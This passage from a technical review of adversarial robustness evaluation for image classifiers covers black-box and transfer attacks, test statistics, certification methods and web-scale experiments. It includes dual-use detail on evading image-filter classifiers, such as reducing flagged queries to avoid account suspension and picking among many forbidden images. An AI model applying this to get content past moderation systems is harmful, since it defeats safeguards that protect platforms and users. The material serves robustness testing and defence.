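4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

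Each attempt uses one query. On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start at 50 pixels a side and shrink to three. Squares work well because many networks first process an image in small square windows, and a solid block of changed pixels fills more of these windows than scattered pixels do.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and a limit of 10,000 queries. The attack succeeded on every image that the network had classified correctly, with a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. That mean is about 4,000 times smaller than the number of queries needed for one finite-difference gradient. It rose to 401 when they changed scattered pixels independently instead of squares. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the initial stripes were enough for at least half the images. However, neither network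 had a defence, and the budget was more than three times the leaderboard's 4/255.

### Working from labels alone

A small change to an image usually leaves the model's label the same, so an attacker can't tell from the label whether the change helped. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, where it switches from one category to another.

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary attack starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and queries the model. If the model still misclassifies the image, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and queries again. The attacker undoes any step that restores the correct answer. The attacker also adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half succeed,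 the rate expected if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

With enough queries, this random walk found changes about as small as those from white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for two strong gradient attacks. But the walk needed more than 100,000 queries to find such small changes reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023).

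HopSkipJump needs fewer queries because it also learns from the steps that fail. Each round begins with a binary search along the line between the misclassified image and the original. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the line's length. The attacker then adds B small random changes, one at a time, to the image at the boundary and computes

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

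where u_b is a random direction, δ is a small step size, and φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the result and −1 if it does not. Directions that lead to an error count as they are, and the others count in reverse, so the average points roughly along the gradient. Finally, the attacker moves the image in direction g, halving the step until the image is misclassified, and begins the next round.

The table gives the median L2 distance from the original that each attack reached on undefended networks, as measured by Chen and colleagues.

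| Queries per image | CIFAR-10, Boundary | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Boundary | ImageNet, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

The leaderboard's L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Testers running HopSkipJump on the same model would therefore report success on fewer than half the images if they stopped at 1,000 queries, and on more than half if they stopped at 5,000.

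### Why attacks transfer

If a transfer attacker moves an image a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_T\rVert\cos\theta$$

where ∇L_T is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 makes the step as good as a white-box step, and a cosine of 0 makes it useless. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even a cosine of 0.1 gives the attacker far more than chance would.

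Gradients can align because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries and rely on similar patterns in the images, including some that people do not notice. Attackers also try to avoid changes that work only on the surrogate. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists several ways to do this, such as carrying over part of the gradient from earlier steps, varying the input, and attacking several surrogates together.

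### Choosing a surrogate

Adversarial training changes which patterns a network relies on, so it changes how well the network serves as a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared adversarially trained and standard versions of 36 architectures. Its transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with 2,000 ImageNet images and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

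| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target. Standard surrogates did much less damage to adversarially trained targets than one might infer from the 48.09%, because the adversarially trained models classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered images correctly.

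Awad and colleagues explain the result with maps of the pixels that most influenced each network. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard network relied on feather texture and patches of background. Disrupting the body parts should confuse any network that recognises ostriches. This explanation is plausible, but a few example images are weak evidence for it.

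In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that adversarially trained surrogates raised attack success rates against robust targets by an average of 6.42 percentage points at a perturbation budget of 4/255. For one attack on a leading model, the success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Against a standard ResNet-50, however, adversarially trained surrogates lowered success rates by an average of 35.19 points. Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when the architectures were very different.

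The strength of the adversarial training may explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of only 2/255, whereas Djilani and colleagues used much more robust surrogates. Mild training might make a surrogate's gradients smoother without greatly changing the patterns it relies on. The attack budgets also differed by a factor of four, and neither study separates the two effects. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found in 14,950 evaluations that attacks transfer better between models trained in the same way, which favours the account in *RobustBlack*. A tester simulating an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained should try both kinds of surrogate.

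### Results on defended models

Many published black-box success rates were measured on undefended models, and they fall sharply when the target is adversarially trained. In *RobustBlack*, LGV, a strong transfer attack, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on about 90% of images and an adversarially trained one on less than 3%. The table gives attack success rates on four adversarially trained models, using the leaderboard's 5,000 ImageNet images and its budget of 4/255. SignFlip is a decision-based attack, and LGV used a standard network as its surrogate.

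| Target | AutoAttack (white-box) | Square (scores) | SignFlip (labels) | LGV (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 2.92% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 1.07% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.03% |

The models that best resist AutoAttack also best resist the other attacks, so a white-box score partly predicts black-box robustness. One exception is a model that ranked second on the leaderboard at the time and combines a robust network with a standard one. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than models with ordinary adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest this happened because the surrogate models resembled its standard network.

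### Designing a sound test

A black-box result needs a stated query limit and a fixed perturbation budget, and any average number of queries should be reported with the success rate. The average usually covers only successful attacks, so succeeding on difficult images raises an attack's average. In one L2 comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the Square attack averaged 1,100 queries and a rival 651, but Square failed on 7.1% of images and the rival on 35.5%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square averaged 352 queries and the rival 647.

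A fair comparison also requires giving attacks the same starting knowledge. Suya and colleagues re-examined an attack that used four surrogate models and had beaten Square, which used none. They gave Square the same surrogates by trying a transfer attack first and running Square only on the images where it failed. This reduced the average from 2,317 queries to 117, compared with 1,242 for the other attack.

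Surrogates can give the attacker too much help, because researchers often train them on the same public dataset as the target. A real attacker may know neither the target's training data nor its list of categories. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that such knowledge inflates transfer success rates. Suya and colleagues think the most realistic attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, and they found little work on this case.

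Stopping a transfer attack too early makes the target look safer than it is. Testers commonly run 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. Suya and colleagues found that one targeted attack succeeded less than 20% of the time at 40 steps but nearly 80% of the time when it ran longer. They recommend continuing until the success rate levels off, and comparing attacks by running time instead of number of steps.

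The attacker cannot easily tell when to stop, because success on the surrogate reaches 100% almost immediately, long before success on the target peaks. Against one adversarially trained target, the success rate peaked after about ten steps even though the surrogate's loss kept rising. If a tester picks the best step by checking the target, the attack is in effect no longer query-free.

### The price of a flagged query

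Some queries cost the attacker more than others. If a website uses a classifier to block forbidden images, every query that the classifier recognises as forbidden may lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags, c₀ is the basic price of any query, and c_flagged is the additional price of a flagged one. They measured six attack set-ups on ImageNet, counting a query as flagged if the model still gave the answer that the attacker wanted to avoid. In every case, at least half the queries were flagged. To reach a median change of 8/255, HopSkipJump made 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged. RayS, another decision-based attack, made 328, of which 244 were flagged.

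An attacker can make fewer flagged queries by making more ordinary ones. Suppose a binary search locates the boundary in ten queries, about five of them flagged. The attacker could instead start on the unflagged side and move towards the boundary in steps of 1/1,024 of the line, stopping at the first flagged query. This takes about 512 queries on average, but only one is flagged. The slower search costs less if being flagged adds more than about 125 times the price of an ordinary query.

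Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to reduce RayS's flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while making 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. The tradeoff was much worse for their L2 version of HopSkipJump, which made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries to reduce flagged ones by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. They recommend reporting both counts so that readers can weigh the two for their own system.

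### When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack

A black-box attack that finds more errors than a white-box one is a sign that the white-box search is failing. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its developers had trained it against L-infinity changes, but the test used L2 changes of up to 2.5. One run of PGD, a white-box attack, reduced robust accuracy to 69.2%, and 100 runs from different random starting points reduced it to 36.0%. One run of Square, a black-box attack, reduced it to 2.4%. Three other black-box attacks left it between 32.4% and 94.9%, so limited access did not itself help. Square succeeded because it does not depend on the gradient.

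When the gradients are informative, black-box attacks usually find fewer errors than white-box attacks, so their success rates understate the worst case. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack*, Square succeeded on 16.05% of images and AutoAttack on 43.84%. Square's queries therefore missed more than half of the errors that AutoAttack found within the perturbation budget. A buyer can still use black-box results to estimate how much effort an attack would take.

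The parameters may not stay secret either. An attacker can train a copy of the model on the model's outputs and then run white-box attacks on the copy. Suya and colleagues cite a copying method that uses at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 model. At 1,800 requests a minute, four million queries would take about 37 hours. The attacker could then use the copy to attack any number of images without querying the original model again.

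## What statistics and proofs establish from a small test set

Even a perfect attack measures a classifier's robust accuracy only on the images tested, while a buyer wants to know its robust accuracy on the images it will later be used on. If the test images are a random sample of those later images, statistics can estimate how far off the score is likely to be. For an individual image, a mathematical proof can rule out every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

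### How precise a score is

Suppose the test images are a random sample from a much larger collection. The standard error is the typical gap between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole collection. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.45 percentage points for a robust accuracy of 71% on 10,000 images, and 0.70 points for 57% on the 5,000 images in the leaderboard's ImageNet test. For about 95% of samples, the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or 0.9 points in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Halving the standard error requires four times as many images, and a million images would reduce the first standard error to 0.045 points.

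With 50 images, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. One model in the leaderboard's documentation scored 52% on 50 images and 59.53% on the full test. That gap is about one standard error, so chance alone could explain it.

The standard error formula accounts only for random variation in which images end up in the test set. It does not account for the choice of attack. An adapted attack lowered one CIFAR-10 model's score from 75.28% to 73.10%, a drop of about five standard errors, on the same images. The formula also does not account for systematic differences between the test images and the images that a product receives.

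### Comparing two models on the same images

If two models each had their own random sample of 10,000 images and scored about 71%, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.64 points. In practice, testers run both models on the same images. Some images are hard for both, and these affect both scores equally, so they drop out of the difference. Only the images on which exactly one model is right affect the lead. If these make up a share d of the n images and the lead is D, then

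$$\text{SE of the lead} = \sqrt{\frac{d-D^2}{n}}$$

If two models disagree in this way on 10% of 10,000 images and one leads by 0.4 points, the leader is right on 520 of the 1,000 disputed images and the other on 480. The standard error is √(0.1/10,000), or 0.32 points, so the 95% interval for the true lead runs from −0.2 to 1.0 points. A thousand flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. With the same disagreement rate, the tester would need about 24,000 images for the 95% interval around a 0.4-point lead to exclude zero. If the models disagreed on only 2% of the images, the standard error would be 0.14 points, and 10,000 images would be enough.

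The top two models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are 0.61 points apart under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. That lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if one model is right and the other wrong on fewer than about 9.7% of the images. A tester needs the result for each image to check this, because the two scores alone do not show how often the models disagree.

### Rare errors and an attacker who can choose

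The best CIFAR-10 models fail on about a quarter of attacked images, and a few thousand images are enough to measure a failure rate that high. Some products need a far lower rate. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the probability that it causes no errors on n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

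If an attack fails on all 10,000 test images, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 3 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests if the attack never succeeds, or 4.7 million if it succeeds once. Near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video, add much less information than unrelated images. The bound holds only for the attack that the tester ran.

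An attacker rarely has to start from a random image. Someone who wants to get any one of many forbidden pictures past a filter can prepare them all and use whichever works. If the attack succeeds on a share p of images, the probability that it works on at least one of N unrelated images is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An attack that fails on 99.9% of images (p = 0.001) still has a 63% chance of working on at least one of 1,000 independently chosen images (N = 1,000). Against a model with 71% robust accuracy, ten images give a 97% chance. An attacker with a copy of the model can find an image that works before sending anything to the real system.

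This puts the tester at a large disadvantage. Ten thousand tests without an error do not rule out an attack success rate of almost 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 images to choose from would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a success rate of about one in a million. To rule out a higher rate, the tester would need to test about 3 million images without an error, 300 times as many as the attacker has.

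The formula overstates the danger when an attacker needs to alter one particular image, since N is then 1, or when all the candidate images resemble one another and attacks on them succeed or fail together. It understates the danger when an attacker can tell in advance which images are vulnerable, for example because the model's two highest logits are close.

### Whether repeated use wears out a test set

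All these calculations assume that nobody chose the model by its performance on the test images. But researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for years. If they try many variants and keep the one with the highest score, they may keep one that happens to suit those particular images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by building new test sets in the same way as the old ones. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection its creators used, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels. They then ran existing models on the old and new images without adversarial attacks.

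| Test set | Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model in the study | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Older method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Sampling error cannot explain drops this large, since a 99.99% interval for 10,000 images is at most 2 points either way. The models kept nearly the same ranking. If tuning had inflated the original scores, the later, most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy, but they generally lost less than earlier ones. Each additional point on the original test set went with 1.69 additional points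 on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting to the old ones was an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy. They could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new images by about the same number of points, because that would also leave the models' ranking unchanged.

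A second experiment supports their explanation. They measured how often workers agreed that a Flickr image showed its category, and used these rates to build three versions of the new ImageNet test, all containing only correctly labelled images. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match the original test's rate of agreement, 3.2 points lower on a version with clearer images, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the clearest images. A reasonable choice in data collection therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, many times the sampling error.

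The matching was imperfect. An agreement rate based on ten or so workers is partly luck, so images picked for a high measured rate tend to have a true rate below the measured one. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the rates again and corrected for this bias. Only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop on ImageNet then remained unexplained, so overfitting could account for even less of the drop.

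Robust accuracy on the original images also predicts robust accuracy on the rebuilt sets. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked hundreds of adversarially trained models and found that a linear fit to their scores on the original images explained 99% of the variation on each of the two rebuilt sets. Croce and colleagues also found a clear positive correlation on variants of CIFAR-10. However, a strong overall correlation is little help in ranking models with similar scores. For example, PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original ImageNet images, but the two tied on the new ones.

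### Looking for the weakest cases

A model's average robustness can be good even when one group of images is much easier to attack than the rest. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) looks for such cases with a method from privacy research. Testers plant unusual examples, called canaries, in the training data and study how the model behaves on them. The canaries in this paper are deliberately mislabeled training images.

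In the main experiment, they used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. They first trained a reference model on the correct labels and gave each training image the score

$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

where m is the correct category's lead over its strongest rival and the last term adds up the sizes of the lead's slopes for all the pixel values. This estimates how small an attacker could make the lead by moving every value by ε, assuming that the slopes stay constant. They took the 500 images with the lowest scores, which was 1% of the training set, relabelled each as its strongest rival, and trained a new model adversarially on the altered data.

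The new model learned the wrong label for 337 of the 500 canaries. Jung and Szyller ran 20 steps of PGD on each of the 337, with a budget of 8/255, to push the model's answer back to the true category. This worked for 307, or 91.10%. An ordinary attack on the same model succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the model had classified correctly. Jung and Szyller interpret the gap as evidence of failures that standard tests largely miss.

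But the two attacks move the model's answer in opposite directions. The ordinary attack alters a picture of a cat to move the answer away from "cat". The canary attack starts with a picture of a cat that the model calls a dog and moves the answer towards "cat", which thousands of correctly labelled training images support. When the canary attack succeeds, the model gives the right answer, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

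A control experiment in the same paper allows a fairer comparison. Jung and Szyller matched each canary with a training image that had the same true category and a similar score, but did not change the image's label. The model misclassified 119 of these 500 images as the strongest rival without any attack, and Jung and Szyller attacked those 119 in the same way as the canaries.

| Images attacked | Model's answer before the attack | Aim of the attack | Success rate |
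|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | Correct | Any wrong category | 36.82% |
| Canaries | Wrong | True category | 91.10% |
| Matched images with correct labels | Wrong | True category | 99.16% |

The images that nobody had relabelled were even easier to push back to their true category, and they needed a smaller change (2.82/255 on average, compared with 3.87/255). The high rate for canaries therefore mostly shows that misclassified images near a boundary are easy to correct. It does not show that 91% of correctly classified images in any group would fail under attack. Testing that would require pushing the matched images that the model classified correctly away from their true category, which Jung and Szyller do not report doing.

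Another of their tests suggests that the recovery rate partly measures memorisation, so a lower rate can mean that a model has learned false labels more firmly. When they put ten copies of each canary in the training data instead of one, the model learned the wrong label for 60.2% of canaries, up from 25.0%, and the recovery rate fell from 65.60% to 35.88%. The model's ordinary robust accuracy also fell, by about 2 points.

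The selection score may be more useful than the canaries themselves. The model misclassified 23.80% of the matched images as one particular rival class, even though it had trained on them with correct labels. It misclassified only 18.84% of ordinary test images, counting errors into any class. The score therefore seems to find images the model is prone to misclassify, and an attacker with a similar model could use it to choose which images to attack first.

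### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance alters the model's answer for a given image. Randomized smoothing, one way to obtain certificates, works with almost any classifier. The tester adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common answer as the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

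$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$$

Here p_lower is a cautious estimate of how often the original classifier gives the top answer under noise, and must be above one half. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the image after an attacker moves it by δ. When δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, which limits how far the share of "cat" answers can fall. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on one side and everything else on the other. The share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which equals one half exactly when ‖δ‖ = R.

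Jung and Szyller use σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. Suppose the classifier labels 9,900 of them "cat". The observed share is 99%, and the lower bound on the true share at 99.9% confidence is about 98.65%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is 2.21, the radius is 0.25 × 2.21 = 0.55, slightly more than the leaderboard's L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. It also covers any L-infinity change of up to about 2.5/255, though not the usual 8/255, because changing all 3,072 values by 2.5/255 gives an L2 distance of 0.55.

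The number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same answer, the cautious estimate of that answer's share would be 99.93% and the radius 0.80. Using 100,000 copies would increase the radius only to 0.95. Adding more noise gives a larger radius for the same share of copies with the top answer, but it also makes the images harder to classify. In Jung and Szyller's experiment, a smoothed ResNet-18 classified 74.41% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.07% of all test images, the correct answer was certified to a radius of at least 0.25.

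These certificates are also statistical. At a confidence level of 99.9%, each has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being invalid because of an unlucky sample of noise, so up to ten in 10,000 would be invalid on average.

### Certificates from interval bounds

Interval bound propagation involves no randomness. The tester replaces each pixel value in an image with the range the attacker may choose from, then calculates the possible range of every later number in the network. If the correct category's lowest possible lead in score over every other category is above zero, no permitted change to that image can cause an error.

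A small made-up network shows both the method and its main weakness. Its two pixels have values x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.40, and the cat's lead is

$$\text{lead} = h_2 - 2.5\,h_1,\qquad h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$$

The lead starts at 0.65. With a budget of 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Then h₁ is at most 0.20 and h₂ at least 0.80, so the lead is at least 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, which certifies the image.

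With a budget of 0.10, h₁ is at most 0.30 and h₂ is at least 0.70. The lower bound on the lead is now −0.05, so the method fails, even though the true minimum is 0.15 and no attack can succeed. The bound is too low because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂. These cannot occur together, since the first requires a high x₁ and the second a low x₁.

Stronger verifiers recover some of this lost precision by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is no greater than x₂, h₁ is zero and the lead is at least 0.70. Otherwise, the lead equals 3.5x₂ − 1.5x₁, which is at least 3.5 × 0.30 − 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.15. Both cases are safe, so the image can be certified at 0.10. Splitting works for any network built from such units, but the number of cases can double with each unit that needs splitting, and a real network may have many thousands of units.

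### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers on common problems. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Within a time limit, the verifier must either prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or find a counterexample. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

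The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It bounds each number the network computes as a function of the inputs, and splits problems into cases. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

Proving that no error exists was much harder than finding one. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, ran PGD, then tried simple bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

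The winner's 94% success rate does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of images on an ordinary classifier. Almost a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input values. The two CIFAR-10 vision transformers, a common type of image model, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, while the robust ImageNet model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* has a billion. The competition includes one network with 138 million parameters, but only in 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change only one pixel.

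Certified accuracy on a full test set is a better guide for a buyer. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives the possible range of robust accuracy on the test set, from the share of images certified to the share either certified or unresolved.

| CIFAR-10 network and L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved | Possible robust accuracy |
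|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At 8/255, the verifier determines robust accuracy to within about 1.3 points, which no attack could do alone, but the classifier it verifies is weak. The leaderboard's best model resists all known attacks on about twice as many images, though nobody has proved a lower bound on its robust accuracy. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the other network but could be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images.

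A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Rounding causes some disputes, since many verifiers' calculations assume exact arithmetic while a computer rounds at every step. A counterexample very close to the boundary may therefore be valid on one machine but not on another. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

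### From single images to a whole distribution

Each certificate applies to one image, so the 35.49% summarises 10,000 separate proofs. Applying it to other images requires the same statistics as any other score. Even if those images come from the same source as the test set, the 95% interval is 0.9 points either way.

A product could compute a new certificate for every image it receives. If the certified radius is at least as large as any change an attacker might have made, the model's answer is the same as it would have been for the original image, but that answer may still be wrong. Jung and Szyller's interval-bound model had certificates for the false labels of some canaries, and their attacks never restored the true label within the certified radius.

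Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, proved a guarantee about average accuracy over a whole distribution of inputs. They measure a shift by its Wasserstein distance. To calculate this, one pairs the original images with the shifted ones so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and that average is the Wasserstein distance. The model adds noise to each input once before classifying it. For Gaussian noise and L2 distance, a shift of size ε changes the model's expected accuracy by at most

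$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

The argument again uses overlapping clouds of noise. If an image moves by a distance t, the chance of a correct answer changes by at most ψ(t), the share of the noise cloud that no longer overlaps. The curve ψ flattens as t grows, so the average of ψ over many images is at most ψ at the average distance they move. The bound depends only on that average distance, so it holds even if an attacker changes some images a great deal and leaves others alone.

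With σ = 0.25 and an average change of 0.1, accuracy can fall by at most 15.9 points. A model with 80% accuracy under noise would keep at least 64.1%, whether the attacker moved every image by 0.1 or a tenth of them by 1.0. Each prediction needs only one noisy copy of the image, while ordinary smoothing needs thousands. But the guarantee doesn't apply to individual images, and the 80% is still an estimate from a test sample.

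Kumar and colleagues also apply the method to changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, by adding noise to the transformation's settings instead of to the pixels. A strong colour change may alter every pixel value a lot but the settings only a little, so the guarantee can still be useful. But someone has to specify the transformation in advance, and it must not change the true labels.

The pixel version of the bound weakens quickly. At an average L2 change of 1.0, the same as changing every value in a small CIFAR-10 image by less than five steps out of 255, it allows accuracy to fall by 95 points. Photographs from a new source usually differ from the old ones by much more, so testers have to measure robust accuracy on the new images directly.

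## Experiments on web-scale, shifted and generated images

Xie and colleagues ran the first white-box test on a million images, using pictures from the web. They attacked the five leading ImageNet models of the time, and the share of predictions that withstood the attacks was less than a third of the share on ImageNet.

### A million web images

The images came from Conceptual Captions 3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web images. Many of its links had expired, so Xie and colleagues deleted the placeholders that had replaced missing images. They then deleted images with no meaningful content, such as random icons.

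The last filter removed unusual images. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turned each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar images had nearby embeddings. Xie and colleagues used these embeddings to estimate each image's local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data spreads around it. They kept the million images whose values were closest to the median and named the dataset CC1M.

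Web images have captions but no ImageNet labels, so nobody can calculate robust accuracy on them. Xie and colleagues replaced the correct label with the model's own answer for the unaltered image. They call the result relative robustness:

$$\text{relative robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=f(x_i)\big]$$

This measure is more lenient than robust accuracy because it counts a wrong answer as robust if the attack fails to change it. For example, a model with 60% robust accuracy on ten images has a relative robustness of 70% if the attack also fails to change one wrong answer.

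Xie and colleagues used the Probability Margin Attack, their fast version of PGD, on both sets of images. Relative robustness fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on CC1M, and the ranking of the five models changed. AutoAttack was too slow for a million images, so they ran it on a random subset of 10,000. The table compares results on this subset with robust accuracy on ImageNet, and its last two columns give relative robustness.

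| Model | ImageNet, AutoAttack | Web subset, AutoAttack | Web subset, PGD with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two classifiers | 58.31% | 16.64% | 29.46% |
| Swin-L | 57.26% | 16.30% | 20.66% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 56.42% | 16.78% | 20.26% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a different first stage | 55.86% | 17.58% | 22.76% |
| Swin-B | 54.30% | 16.54% | 22.24% |

A weak attack overestimates robustness more on the web images than on ImageNet. PGD with cross-entropy gives estimates 4% to 16% higher than AutoAttack's on ImageNet and 21% to 77% higher on the web subset.

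### What caused the drop

The difference from the ImageNet score came from the source of the images, not their number. A random sample of 10,000 web images gave 16% to 18%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and the full million gave a similar result. Testing on a million additional ImageNet-like photographs would probably have given something close to the ImageNet score.

The new ranking rests on small differences. On the subset, the top and bottom models are 1.3 points apart, and the lower four are within half a point of one another, which is about what chance could produce. On a million images, the standard error is about 0.04 points, so even small differences between the models would be real. They would hardly matter to a buyer, though, because every model fails on more than 80% of the images.

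Many web pictures show nothing that ImageNet has a category for. ImageNet has categories for suits and bow ties but none for actors, so a model given a portrait of an actor has to choose an object in the picture. If it gives "suit" 12% and "bow tie" 11%, a tiny change can reverse their order. This counts as a successful attack under relative robustness, although neither answer was right. None of the filters checked whether an image showed an ImageNet category.

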